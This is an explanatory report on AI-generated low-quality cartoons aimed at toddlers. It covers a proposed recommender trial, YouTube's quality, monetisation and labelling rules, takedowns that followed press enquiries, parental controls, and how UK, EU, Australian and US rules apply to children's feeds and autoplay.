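YouTube's engineers find it hard to optimise for satisfaction because they have to wait days or weeks for results. Language and self-control take months or years to develop, and many other things influence them. A recommender has to choose the next video long before anyone can see how a child's vocabulary has developed, so it needs a proxy, a quicker measure that stands in for the real goal.

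"What gets measured gets designed for," Lowenstein told the Brookings webinar. He said PBS Kids asks whether children become more curious, improve in early reading or maths, or strengthen their executive function. A platform could adopt the same goals, but it can't test every video on children. In the meta-analysis of vocabulary learning described earlier, videos raised children's scores by 0.20 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 400 children to watch the video and another 400 for comparison.

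Researchers could more realistically test groups of videos that share a feature. They might compare 20 stories that pause for an answer with the same stories without the pauses, and train a quality score on the features that helped. This is similar to how YouTube predicts survey answers from a small sample, except that researchers would measure what children learned.

Any proxy will become less reliable once creators start designing for it. If the score rewards pauses, some creators will add long silences that don't follow a question. The platform would have to keep testing new videos on children, change the score when it stopped matching the results, and keep some details of the score private. It should also watch for harms that the score doesn't measure. Parents might allow an extra hour of viewing because the recommended videos are excellent, and the child could lose more from missing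 an hour of play and conversation than they gained from the videos.

Because babies learn so little from even an accurate video, it may be more sensible for a recommender to aim for short sessions that are easy to end instead of a quality score.

### An experiment a platform could run

A platform could test a new recommender on families with children aged two to four who already watch its videos regularly. It would randomly assign each family to the current ranking or one that gives extra weight to quality. It would also randomly decide whether sessions end at a natural stopping point that the parent has set. This gives four groups:

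| | Current ending | Natural stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| **Current ranking** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Quality-weighted ranking** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Every family helps to answer both questions. Comparing groups 1 and 2 with groups 3 and 4 shows the effect of the ranking, and comparing groups 1 and 3 with groups 2 and 4 shows the effect of the stopping point.

The effect on language would probably be small, because the recommender controls only part of a child's day. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would normally take about 1,600 children in each group. If the researchers tested the children at the start, and those scores explained half the variation in later scores, about 800 in each group would be enough. To allow for one family in five dropping out, the platform would need to recruit about 2,000 families, which is a tiny number for YouTube.

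In the first few weeks, researchers would measure:

- how much the children watched, and how much of it started automatically;
- the quality of those videos, as rated by people who didn't know which group the child was in;
- how often turning off the screen led to a struggle, from a short diary kept by the parent.

After six months, testers who didn't know which group each child was in would measure vocabulary and executive function. Parents would also record a few ordinary days to show whether sleep, play or conversation had changed. The researchers should choose the main outcome and publish their plan before the trial starts. Otherwise the platform could look through a dozen results and report only the best one.

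Researchers could not ethically assign toddlers to a feed of slop to measure the harm, so every group in such a trial would have to receive a service at least as good as the one it would have had anyway. Parents would need a plain explanation and the freedom to withdraw their child at any time. The platform should collect only the data the trial needs, never use it for advertising, and respect legal limits on profiling children. University researchers, not the company, should assign children to groups, hold the test results and have the right to publish them. An independent panel should be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

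The trial would also help with the proxy problem, because researchers could check which early measures best predicted the children's vocabulary six months later. If the reviewers' quality ratings predicted it well, the platform would have some reason to rely on them when it next changed the recommender. If only the time spent in conversation did, the platform would have learned that its recommender can help a three-year-old most by ending the viewing session on time.

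## What have platforms done about it?

YouTube has rules against most of what is wrong with these videos, including false lessons, jumbled stories and mass production. But it usually penalizes makers by stopping them from earning money, and the video can stay on the site. The best-documented actions against AI channels for young children came in early 2026, after journalists had pointed them out. YouTube has since made AI labels easier to see, though not on cartoons, and in November 2026 it still offered no way to turn off AI videos.

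### YouTube's rules

The most relevant rules are the quality principles for children's videos that YouTube introduced in 2021, which include a list of low-quality types. A "deceptively educational" video promises to teach something like colours or numbers but shows incorrect or unhelpful information. A "hard to follow" video has a jumbled story or none at all, which YouTube says is often the result of "mass production or autogeneration". These two descriptions cover the song in which green means right and the horse that hatches from an egg.

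Three other sets of rules decide which videos can enter YouTube Kids, which channels can earn money and which videos need an AI label.

| Rule | What breaks it | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality principles | Low-quality Made for Kids videos | YouTube's reviewers | Few or no advertisements on the video; a channel that specialises in such videos can lose its place in the Partner Program |
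| Entry to YouTube Kids | Clickbait, keyword stuffing, mash-ups of unrelated children's themes, or material unsuitable for the age setting | Automated systems, reviewers and parents' reports | YouTube leaves the video out of the app, but it can stay on the main site |
| Mass production | Videos that look templated or interchangeable | YouTube's reviewers | The whole channel can lose its income |
| Disclosure | Realistic AI content that the creator hasn't declared | The creator and, since May 2026, an automatic detector | A label; for repeat offenders, removal of videos or suspension from the Partner Program |

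None of these rules requires YouTube to take down a cartoon that teaches the wrong letters, but its *Child safety policy* bans violence, sexual themes and other mature themes in videos aimed at young children. Lajka sent YouTube a video in which animals changed colour after an injection, and YouTube removed it, citing its child safety rules. Similar videos stayed up on the same channel.

YouTube's reviewers can't watch every video, because users upload more than 20 million a day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Watching one minute of each would take more than 40,000 people working eight-hour shifts. When YouTube decides whether a channel can earn money, its reviewers may focus on the channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, those with the most watch time, and its titles and thumbnails. This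 is a sensible way to check a channel with 10,000 videos, because most of the viewing probably comes from a few of them.

### Paying for mass-produced videos

YouTube has rewritten its rule against mass-produced videos twice. In July 2025 it renamed "repetitious content" as "inauthentic content" and made clear that the term included mass-produced videos. YouTube called the update minor because such videos had never been eligible to earn money.

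In July 2026 YouTube divided the rule into three parts. The first covers generic or repetitive videos, the second "unsatisfying or off-putting" ones, such as those that rely on shock, and the third AI personas that pose as experts on subjects like health. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules themselves had not changed. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) reported that the new wording took effect on 16 July and does not ban AI videos.

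Even if YouTube's practice hasn't changed, its new wording fits AI slop for toddlers better. Until July 2026, the guidance allowed a channel to earn money if an average viewer could clearly tell one video from another. A channel with one song about cars and another about breakfast could argue that it met this test, although the guidance also excluded AI videos made from generic templates. YouTube now expects each video to offer "creative, educational, or other value". It also excludes videos that join unrelated AI clips to surprise or shock the viewer, which would cover many of the clips the Times found.

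Losing advertising income should discourage creators who are making money, but it does not affect those who have never qualified for the Partner Program and are still hoping for a hit. Suspending a channel also does not remove its existing videos from the feed.

### Why most cartoons have no label

In March 2024, YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI content, meaning anything a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place or event. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* exempted animation and anything clearly unrealistic. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop adults from being misled by fake footage of a tornado, but it covers most AI videos for toddlers. It also assumes that the viewer can tell what is unrealistic.

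YouTube may require creators to disclose AI-generated music even if the cartoon it accompanies is exempt. An April 2026 version of YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* lists "synthetically generating music" among its examples of what requires disclosure. Read literally, this would cover an AI-generated nursery rhyme. But the same page says that the rule applies to content that seems realistic, so a creator could reasonably be unsure whether to disclose one.

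In May 2026 YouTube made its AI labels more prominent on photorealistic videos, moving them from the expanded description to just below the player, or onto the picture itself in Shorts. For animation, any disclosure stays in the expanded description, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). YouTube also introduced a detector that adds a label when it finds "significant photorealistic AI use" that the creator hasn't declared. An AI cartoon may therefore have no label anywhere, because its maker doesn't have to declare the use of AI and the detector targets only photorealistic content.

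Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, which protects them from the detector's mistakes but also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels. But labels are permanent on videos made with YouTube's own AI tools and on files whose C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, shows that they are fully AI-generated.

YouTube gave no error rates when it announced the detector. At YouTube's scale, even a good detector makes many mistakes. Suppose a fifth of 20 million daily uploads are AI-generated, and the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day it would miss 400,000 AI videos and falsely label 160,000 others. Creators can correct a false label in YouTube Studio, but if YouTube used the same detector to decide who gets paid, wrongly flagged creators would lose income.

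### Who found the bad channels?

In January, Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reported that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had made fighting AI slop a priority for 2026. The actions below are the main ones reporters and researchers have documented, though the last is unconfirmed.

| When | What came before it | What happened | Children's channels? |
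|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | Kapwing's report on slop channels in November 2025 | 11 channels disappeared and five lost all their videos | Mostly not, as far as the named examples show |
| February 2026 | Questions from the Times | YouTube suspended five channels from earning, blocked them from YouTube Kids and removed four individual videos | Yes |
| March 2026 | The 74's investigation | YouTube acted against at least seven channels | Yes |
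| August 2026, unconfirmed | Reportedly, YouTube's own detection | YouTube closed 130,000 channels | Unknown |

The best-known figure is from January, when Constantin reported that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views and 35 million subscribers. Kapwing's more precise count, as reported by Net Influencer, was that 11 of the 16 were gone and the other five still existed but had no videos. Tubefilter, also citing Kapwing, put the total at 18 or more. The 16 channels' views equal about 7.5% of the 63 billion that Kapwing had counted across 278 slop channels. The channels that reporters named include one devoted to *Dragon Ball* and another called Imperio de Jesus, so the removals are weak evidence of action on children's video.

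It is also unclear who emptied the five channels. When Semafor exposed a network of AI-scripted political channels in September 2026, most became unavailable within days. According to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, YouTube had removed some for breaking its rules, while the owners of others seemed to have deleted their channels or videos themselves.

Sullivan's article in The 74 gives two different counts of the channels YouTube terminated. An update says YouTube terminated six for violating its terms of service and one for spam, but the text below it still refers to action against at least seven channels, with two terminated. The update is probably the later count.

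The August claim, if true, would change how we judge the platforms' response. *Youtube Deletes 130,000 User Channels of Useless AI Slop* (Mark, 2026) reports that Google used a model to find 50,000 clusters of related channels. Looking for clusters would be a good way to catch owners who spread their uploads over many accounts. But the post is from an investment blog and relies on a YouTube video, and YouTube does not appear to have confirmed the number.

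On this record, at least 12 AI channels for children lost their income or disappeared after press enquiries. There is no confirmed figure for channels that YouTube found by itself, though it may have found some. Reporters write about what happens after their enquiries, and because nobody outside the company sees the channels it rejects on the first day, they can find only those that have survived its checks so far.

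Still, YouTube had accepted all five of the Times's examples into the Partner Program, then suspended them once a journalist sent them in. The channels evidently broke YouTube's own rules, and its reviewers had either not looked or not noticed. It shouldn't be hard for YouTube to spot a channel that posts 48 cartoons a day. The mass deletions of 2017 also followed outside pressure.

YouTube has since begun testing a gentler procedure for some channels that it is about to terminate for spam. Creators get 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or they can delete their whole library and keep their subscribers and monetisation status, according to *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026). The 30 days will help a creator whom YouTube has misjudged, but someone whose videos cost a dollar each to make loses little by deleting them all and starting again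 with the same subscribers.

### Faceless channels made by people

Honest creators who never appear on camera say the campaign against slop is hurting them. Constantin reported in June 2026 that some make their videos entirely by hand, and that they believe the recommender now favours hosts who show their faces. These are complaints, and there is no count of how many channels have wrongly lost views or income.

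YouTube's written rules do give animators some reason to worry. Under the policy on reused material, a whole channel can lose its income if reviewers "cannot clearly tell" that the creator made the videos. One of the policy's examples of acceptable content is a video that mainly features the person who uploaded it. Animators have no such easy proof, since most good cartoons for toddlers never show the people who made them.

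The rule against repetition is a further problem for preschool programmes, because small children learn from repetition. Channels can't earn money from videos that put characters "in the same situation over and over again with the same outcome". *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood* deliberately builds its episodes on a fixed pattern. YouTube allows this in a series if each episode has a distinct storyline, focus or concept, but a reviewer has to watch several episodes to tell a deliberate pattern from a low-effort template.

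YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin described concerns about its accuracy and about whether Google will use the answers to train its own video models. Viewers may also give a bad score to a crude cartoon drawn by a person. The survey is even less useful for toddlers' videos, because toddlers can't answer it.

### What a parent can do with the controls

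A two-year-old can't read an AI label, so the label can help only if an adult sees it. To check for AI cartoons in a feed of half-minute clips, a parent would have to stop each one and open its description, and might still find nothing. Fairplay called the new labels a step in the right direction but insufficient. In its *Statement on YouTube’s Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (2026), Rachel Franz objected that they would miss the "mesmerizing, animated junk" in children's feeds.

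YouTube Kids also lacked the labels. In April 2026 YouTube told the Associated Press that it was developing labels for the app, according to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos*. The automatic labels announced in May did not cover the app, according to the headline of a news story reposted by the blog projuktizonebd. YouTube does not appear to have announced any for it since.

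A label could help a toddler much more if parents could filter by it, because the parent would decide once, in advance, and the child wouldn't have to read anything. But Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, found in mid-November that YouTube had no switch for blocking AI videos and no filter based on the labels. Oisin's alternatives are turning off Shorts, paying for YouTube Premium to avoid AI-generated advertisements, and installing a browser extension. An extension for desktop Chrome won't help a child watching in the YouTube app on a tablet.

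YouTube Kids doesn't seem to have had an AI switch by December either. KBY Technologies' *YouTube Kids or a supervised account* (2026), a guide checked on 30 November, covers content settings, timers and blocked channels. These tools are useful, but each has a gap:

- Blocking a channel works only after someone has noticed it, and the owner can open another.
- A time limit on Shorts, which YouTube announced in January 2026, reduces how many clips a child sees but doesn't change what is in them.
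- A supervised account, which is a version of main YouTube that a parent manages for a child under 13, helps only if the child uses it. Most of the two-year-olds studied by Woods and colleagues watched on a parent's account.

Parents can keep AI slop out of their child's YouTube Kids by allowing only videos they have approved, if they have time to choose the videos and can recognise AI slop when they see it.

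### TikTok, Pinterest and Facebook

Pinterest has gone further than YouTube by letting users choose how much AI content they see. Lajka reported in February that TikTok said it was testing ways to reduce the amount of AI content in a user's feed. Li and Banks (2026) report in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that TikTok has also joined the coalition behind C2PA and is expanding its automatic labelling. They contrast this with Facebook, where a vice president said the company treats slop the same way as content made by people.

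Few toddlers use Pinterest or TikTok, so these controls matter mainly as evidence that a platform can offer them. A filter can remove only what the platform has identified as AI, so one based on YouTube's present labels would let most AI cartoons through. A setting that only reduces AI content would still show some of it. Either control helps only the families who find it, unless the platform turns it on for children by default.

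Platforms also suggest that users press "Not interested" on videos they dislike. Li and Banks cite research suggesting that this often doesn't work. Toddlers also have no reason to press it on videos they like, such as the one with the exploding egg.

### YouTube's defence

YouTube argues that it should judge videos by their quality, whatever tools the maker used. A spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* described generative AI as a tool that can produce both good and bad work. Mohan plans to extend YouTube's existing systems against spam and clickbait while supporting good AI videos. The company says its labels are meant to balance openness with creators' control, which is why a label alone doesn't affect a video's recommendations or earnings.

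The argument about quality is sound, since a ban on all AI-made videos would also remove careful lessons like Engelbrecht's. Google has an interest in this position because it sells video models and has built one of them, Veo 3, into Shorts. But the position would be reasonable even for a company without that interest, as long as it enforced its quality rules.

YouTube says it is stricter on YouTube Kids, where it allows AI-generated content from only a few high-quality channels. If that is accurate, the app protects families far better than the main site does. The claim is hard for parents to check, though. The Times easily found AI videos on the app in its February investigation. The March 2026 version of YouTube's published entry rules for the app doesn't mention AI, and the company doesn't appear to have named the approved channels.

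## What do design codes and online safety laws require outside the United States?

Platforms in the UK and the European Union must assess the risks they pose to children, take special care with children's data and protect children from some kinds of content. Regulators there advise against autoplay for children. But neither these laws nor Australia's clearly require a platform to keep a meaningless video away from a three-year-old. Many of the protections work only if the platform knows a child is watching.

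### The UK's design code

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, often called the Children's code, was the first of its kind. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, to write it. Companies have had to follow it since September 2021, and California later passed its own design code.

The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) sets out 15 standards that explain how the UK's general data protection law, the UK GDPR, applies to children. The code is not a new law, so a company that ignores a standard doesn't automatically break the law. But the ICO and the courts must take the code into account, and the company will find it harder to show that it used children's data fairly. For a serious breach of the law itself, the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is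 higher.

The code covers almost any online service that processes personal data and that under-18s are more likely than not to use, even if the service isn't aimed at children. The ICO's *Services covered by this code* explains that Parliament wanted to include the services that children use in reality. The code therefore covers both main YouTube and YouTube Kids. It applies to on-demand video but not to scheduled television.

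### What the code expects of a recommender

Companies must treat the best interests of the child as a primary consideration when they design a service. This is the broadest standard and the hardest to enforce by itself, because a primary consideration needn't be the only one.

The standard on default settings requires companies to keep any use of a child's data to personalise a service off by default, unless they have a compelling reason not to. The standard on profiling applies this rule to recommenders. Profiling means using someone's data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their interests, so a recommender that uses a child's watch history is profiling the child.

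A company can leave profiling on if it can't provide its core service otherwise, but the ICO interprets this exception narrowly. YouTube would have trouble relying on the exception, since YouTube Kids already works without profiling for new users.

A company that profiles children to recommend videos must protect them from content detrimental to their health or wellbeing. ICO's *Profiling* suggests safeguards such as tagging, human moderation and editorial control, and the regulator tells companies that can't provide suitable safeguards not to profile children for recommendations. The duty to protect children applies even when somebody else uploaded the video. Data protection law makes a platform responsible for what it serves to a child on the basis of that child's data, though not for everything its users post.

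In *Detrimental use of data*, the ICO tells companies to avoid features, such as autoplay, that use personal data to extend a session automatically without the child actively choosing to continue. The ICO based this on a recommendation by the UK's Chief Medical Officers that technology companies take a precautionary approach and remove addictive features while research continues. The ICO's *Children's code standard 5 detrimental use of data* (2021) lists time lost to autoplay and continuous scrolling among the possible harms, along with impeded cognitive and emotional development.

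Nudge techniques are designs that steer people towards one choice, such as a large green "yes" beside a tiny "no". The code bans only nudges to hand over data or weaken privacy settings, so this ban doesn't cover a countdown to the next video. The consultation draft, ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2019), would also have banned nudging children to "extend their use", but the ICO dropped those words from the final standard. For children up to five, the ICO's *Nudge techniques* recommends nudging them towards breaks and providing a way to pause, but companies are free to do something else.

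### New advice and a new duty

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) added part of this approach to the UK GDPR. Since 5 February 2026, a company designing a service that children are likely to use has had to consider how children "can best be protected and supported" when using it, and that they have different needs at different ages. A platform that designed one feed for everyone from two to twelve would struggle to show that it had considered these differences.

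The new duty is still fairly weak. Companies have to take these matters into account when choosing safeguards for their data processing, but the Act doesn't prescribe a result or set a minimum quality for cartoons.

Government advice on screens may turn out to matter more. In March 2026 the UK government published its first guidance for parents of under-fives in England, based on the Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group's *Screen use by children aged under five* (2026). The group recommended no more than an hour a day for children aged two to five, and almost none for those under two. It wanted parents to choose slow, repetitive programmes and avoid fast, short videos. The published guidance tells parents to avoid "fast-paced, social media-style videos", according to Community Practitioner's *England*. (The guidance also advises against AI toys and tools for young children, but that is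 about products a child talks to or plays with, not AI-generated cartoons.)

Under the ICO's code, companies should not use children's data in ways that go against government advice on children's welfare. A platform that uses a three-year-old's watch history to choose a string of fast, short videos arguably does this, which could have legal consequences. Neither the ICO nor a court appears to have tested the argument.

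The ICO expects companies to follow formal precautionary advice even while researchers disagree about the evidence, so it may not help a platform much to object that the science is weak. The advisory group did acknowledge that the evidence was limited and often poor, and the meta-analysis by Hinten, Scarf and Imuta found no reliable overall effect of pace on children's thinking skills. A better objection would be that the advice is for parents. The advisory group also warned parents about handing an adult's phone to a young child, and told those who do it to watch too.

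### Forty clips on a parent's phone

Suppose a father plays "Wheels on the Bus" on YouTube for his three-year-old and goes to make dinner. He is signed in to his own account, and autoplay is on. Over the next 20 minutes, autoplay and some swiping bring up 40 half-minute clips. They include a horse with arms, an alphabet with jumbled letters and a song in which children ride in a car without seatbelts.

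The platform's best defence is that it was serving an adult. The code lets companies either establish each user's age with enough certainty for the risks involved or apply the standards to everyone. If a small child is watching on an adult's account, an age check would correctly confirm that the account holder is an adult and miss the child. But forty nursery clips in a row are good evidence that a small child is watching, and the code covers information that a company infers from behaviour.

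For shared devices, the ICO's *Default settings* also tells services to offer separate profiles whenever possible, so that children don't have to share an adult's privacy settings. YouTube can reply that it offers supervised accounts and a children's app, and that the father used neither. Offering these may satisfy this part of the code, but the child still has the settings that the rest of the code is meant to prevent.

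| Standard | What happens in the session | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | The design favours a longer session | Yes, though a breach would be hard to prove on this basis alone |
| Default settings | Personalisation is on without anyone choosing it for the child | Yes, if YouTube should have recognised that a child was watching |
| Profiling | The watch history helps to choose the clips | Yes, on the same condition |
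| Detrimental use of data | Autoplay keeps adding clips | Yes, if personal data helps to choose them |
| Nudge techniques | Thumbnails and a countdown tempt the child to go on | No, because no privacy choice is involved |
| Upholding published policies | YouTube recommends a video that breaks its own quality principles | Possibly |

The last of these standards requires companies to uphold their own published rules, including their content policies. It gets little attention, but it may be the best way to use the code against bad lessons. The jumbled alphabet video is "deceptively educational" under YouTube's quality principles, though YouTube could answer that it promises there only to restrict the maker's income, not to stop recommending the video.

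Few of the forty clips would count as detrimental in themselves. The ICO's examples of harmful content include videos "depicting or advocating risky or dangerous behaviour by children", which fits the children shown without seatbelts, but they include nothing like the horse with arms. The ICO also states that it does not regulate content and is not an expert on children's health, so it is unlikely to be the first authority to conclude that silly cartoons harm toddlers.

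YouTube could improve this session without identifying the child. It already switches off personalised advertising on Made for Kids videos for every viewer, and could do the same with autoplay.

### A feed that doesn't use the child's data

The code is weakest when a recommender doesn't need to know anything about the child. Suppose the platform can choose the forty clips in one of three ways:

- **From the account's watch history.** This is profiling. John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, told the BBC that TikTok's algorithm "feeds" on data such as how long people watch a video, which brings it under UK rules, according to BBC's *TikTok investigated over use of children's data*.
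- **From the video now playing.** Here the position is less clear. The platform knows that this phone is playing a nursery rhyme, but if it would offer the same next clip to anyone playing that rhyme, it is hardly evaluating the child.
- **From general popularity.** The platform offers everyone the same list, so it isn't profiling this child. Other viewers' data went into the list, and data protection law covers how the platform collected it. But the ICO holds a platform responsible for recommendations based on the child's own data, and there are none here.

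The same distinction applies to autoplay. The code warns against "data-driven autoplay", so the warning may not cover a fixed four-hour playlist, even though a toddler sees no difference between the two.

This gap is large because YouTube says the video now playing is the main signal for choosing the next one on its main service. A company could even reduce its legal risk by switching to a popularity ranking that gives the child worse videos, since the most popular clips are often those that held other toddlers' attention. The 2025 Act may narrow the gap a little, because its wording about how children can best be "protected and supported" refers to their use of the service as well as their data. However, that wording is still part of a duty about data processing.

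### What the ICO has enforced

The ICO has so far focused on keeping children off services that are not meant for them. In 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million for failing to keep out under-13s and for mishandling their data. TikTok dropped its appeal in September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). Reddit's £14.47 million fine over children's data became final in December, according to Wraight's *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn* (2026).

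TikTok first argued that it was processing children's data for artistic purposes, because its algorithm promotes creative videos. Slaughter and May's *Creative differences* explains that the ICO needs a court's permission before it can fine a company for that kind of processing. TikTok lost in the Upper Tribunal. If it had won, a platform showing a feed of nursery rhymes could presumably have claimed the same protection.

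The ICO's work on recommenders is at an earlier stage and concerns older children. In March 2025 it opened an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend videos, and in December it asked Meta for information about Instagram. The ICO's *Children's code strategy progress update* (2025) shows that TikTok was at the time contesting a formal demand for information in the TikTok investigation. The News International confuses that dispute with the appeal against the fine, so its report doesn't establish whether TikTok has dropped both.

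In March 2026, the ICO told YouTube and five other services to strengthen their age checks. In August it was still considering further action against six high-risk services, according to MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026). The ICO also reported that improvements under its strategy, including to location sharing, had affected nearly five million child users. Better age checks might move a ten-year-old to a more suitable service, but they don't help a toddler watching on an adult's account. The ICO doesn't appear to have ordered any platform to change what it recommends to children under five.

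### The Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates content directly, which the design code mostly does not do. Since July 2025, services that children are likely to use have had to assess the risks to children of different ages and protect them from three groups of harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties.

The most serious group is pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Services must prevent children from encountering it. The next group includes bullying, hatred, serious violence, dangerous stunts and encouragement to take harmful substances. The last covers any other content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". In its codes of practice, Ofcom tells riskier services to filter the first group out of children's feeds and make the other two less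 prominent.

Some of the videos described earlier come close to these categories:

| Video | Closest category | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A cartoon carrot saws up a potato | Realistic serious violence against a fictional creature | Perhaps, if a court accepts a potato as a creature and the violence as realistic |
| A teacher eats raw elderberries for the letter E | Encouragement to swallow a harmful substance | Arguably, since a small child may copy the teacher |
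| Children ride in a car without seatbelts | A dangerous challenge or stunt | Probably not, because nobody presents it as one |
| An alphabet has jumbled letters | The catch-all | No, without evidence of significant harm |
| A horse with arms hatches from an egg | The catch-all | No, for the same reason |

Under the Act, harm can result from how a service distributes content as well as from the content itself, so a campaigner could argue that forty meaningless clips are harmful together even if none is harmful alone. But the harm has to be physical or psychological, and in the catch-all group it also has to be significant. The small, short-term effects in the cartoon experiments would hardly qualify, and lost conversation is a drawback of good videos too. Ofcom's examples for this group are content that stigmatises body types and content that promotes depression or despair, which are very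 different from a badly made alphabet song.

The Act's risk assessment is more relevant because a service must consider the features that affect how much children use it, and the Act gives automatic play as an example. On a broad reading, YouTube would have to assess how four hours of autoplay might affect a toddler, regardless of what was playing. But most of the specific duties that follow concern harmful content, which is also the focus of Ofcom's codes.

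In March 2026 Ofcom made four demands of the large platforms, including safer feeds for children. *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026), a summary by the campaign group CARE, reports that the regulator had concerns about the companies' replies. In July Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok does enough to protect children from harmful content (Tate, *Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, is investigating TikTok's child safety measures*, 2026).

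The UK government also consulted until 26 May 2026 on a minimum age for social media and on restricting "risky features like autoplay", according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The UK's data protection regulator calls for urgent action*. A rule against autoplay for children would close much of the gap in the design code if it applied regardless of how the platform chose the next video.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

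Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires any online platform that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It also bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is a minor.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on applying Article 28. They aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. It recommends that platforms turn off autoplay by default for minors, along with other features that encourage excessive use. It also wants recommenders to rely more on what children say they want to see than on signals such as watch time.

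That is good advice for a fourteen-year-old, who can choose some interests and press "show me less of this", but a toddler would need a parent to do this.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and TikTok, must also assess and reduce the serious risks created by their design and recommenders, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must undergo yearly independent audits and offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

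These duties fit the father's session better than anything in UK law. A platform's risk assessment has to cover foreseeable uses of the service, and YouTube can easily foresee that toddlers will watch on their parents' phones. A risk created by a popularity ranking would count, even if no video was prohibited and no child's data was used. However, the guidelines' default settings are for minors' accounts, so autoplay would probably stay on, and Article 28 doesn't oblige a platform to collect more data to find out whether a user is a minor.

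The Commission has started to apply these duties to design. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. TikTok had a right to reply, and the case was mainly about compulsive use rather than poor content. In October 2025 the Commission had also asked YouTube for information on how it protects minors, including through its recommender. It has since been working on the Digital Fairness Act, a further law meant to cover addictive design.

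An older EU law on audiovisual media uses broader language about content, requiring video-sharing platforms to take proportionate measures to protect minors from material that might "impair their physical, mental or moral development". That phrase could cover a dangerous or frightening AI cartoon more easily than the Online Safety Act's categories could. Applying it to a meaningless cartoon would still be difficult, because someone would have to show that the cartoon impairs development, and researchers have not yet shown this.

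### AI labels in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates how people disclose AI-generated content, whoever the audience is. Article 50 creates two separate duties that affect these videos.

EU law requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output, whether cartoons or realistic footage, in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but under a deal on amendments that negotiators reached in May, companies had until 2 December to comply for generators already on the market.

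Since August, people who use the generators professionally have also had to visibly disclose "deep fakes", meaning content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. A cartoon train doesn't qualify, so the Act has much the same gap as YouTube's own labels. If the work is obviously creative or fictional, the maker can disclose the deep fake in a way that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment.

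The invisible marks may be more useful to toddlers than the visible labels. If the marks survive editing and uploading, a platform could detect them in cartoons and let parents filter those cartoons out. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to offer this filter.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest social media services to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government first planned to exempt YouTube, then included it in July 2025. The rule does not cover YouTube Kids.

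The limit applies only to accounts. A toddler in Melbourne can still watch YouTube on a parent's account or without signing in, and will see much the same videos as before. The rule might encourage some parents to install YouTube Kids, which has a smaller catalogue. It could also leave some children worse off, because a child who watches signed out has none of the controls of a supervised account.

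A children's privacy code in Australia may do more for this age group. The law requires the privacy regulator to have the code in place by 10 December 2026, covering social media and many other services that children are likely to use. Like the British code, it will govern personal data, so it too could fail to cover feeds that don't use any.

### How the rules compare

| Rules | Data | Design | Content | Access |
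|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK design code | Profiling off by default; no harmful use of children's data | Autoplay, if it uses personal data | Harmful videos that a service recommends using a child's data | Separate profiles on shared devices |
| UK Online Safety Act | Not its main subject | Recommenders and features that increase risk | Listed harms, plus anything likely to cause significant harm | Age checks for the most harmful content |
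| EU Digital Services Act | No advertising based on profiling minors | Autoplay off for minors (guidelines); risk assessments by the largest platforms | Illegal content and serious risks to minors | Age checks for some services (guidelines) |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not covered | Detectable marks in AI-generated files | Visible disclosure of deep fakes | Not covered |
| Australia's age limit | Limits on data from age checks | Not covered | Not covered | No accounts for under-16s on listed services |
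| Australia's children's privacy code | Children's personal data | Where it involves their data | Not its main subject | Not its main subject |

Australia's age limit would change nothing for a child watching on the father's account, and the default settings for children in the British code and the EU guidelines would help only if YouTube recognised that a child was watching. The EU's requirements for risk assessments and AI marks apply regardless of who is watching, but neither would stop the forty-first clip from playing, and the platform writes its own risk assessment.

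## What does United States law require?

Federal law in the United States limits what YouTube can do with data from people watching children's videos, but it doesn't require the videos to be accurate, coherent or safe for children to imitate. Several states have tried to regulate recommendation systems and autoplay. Technology companies have challenged many of these laws as violations of free speech, and courts have blocked some of the provisions that would matter most to toddlers.

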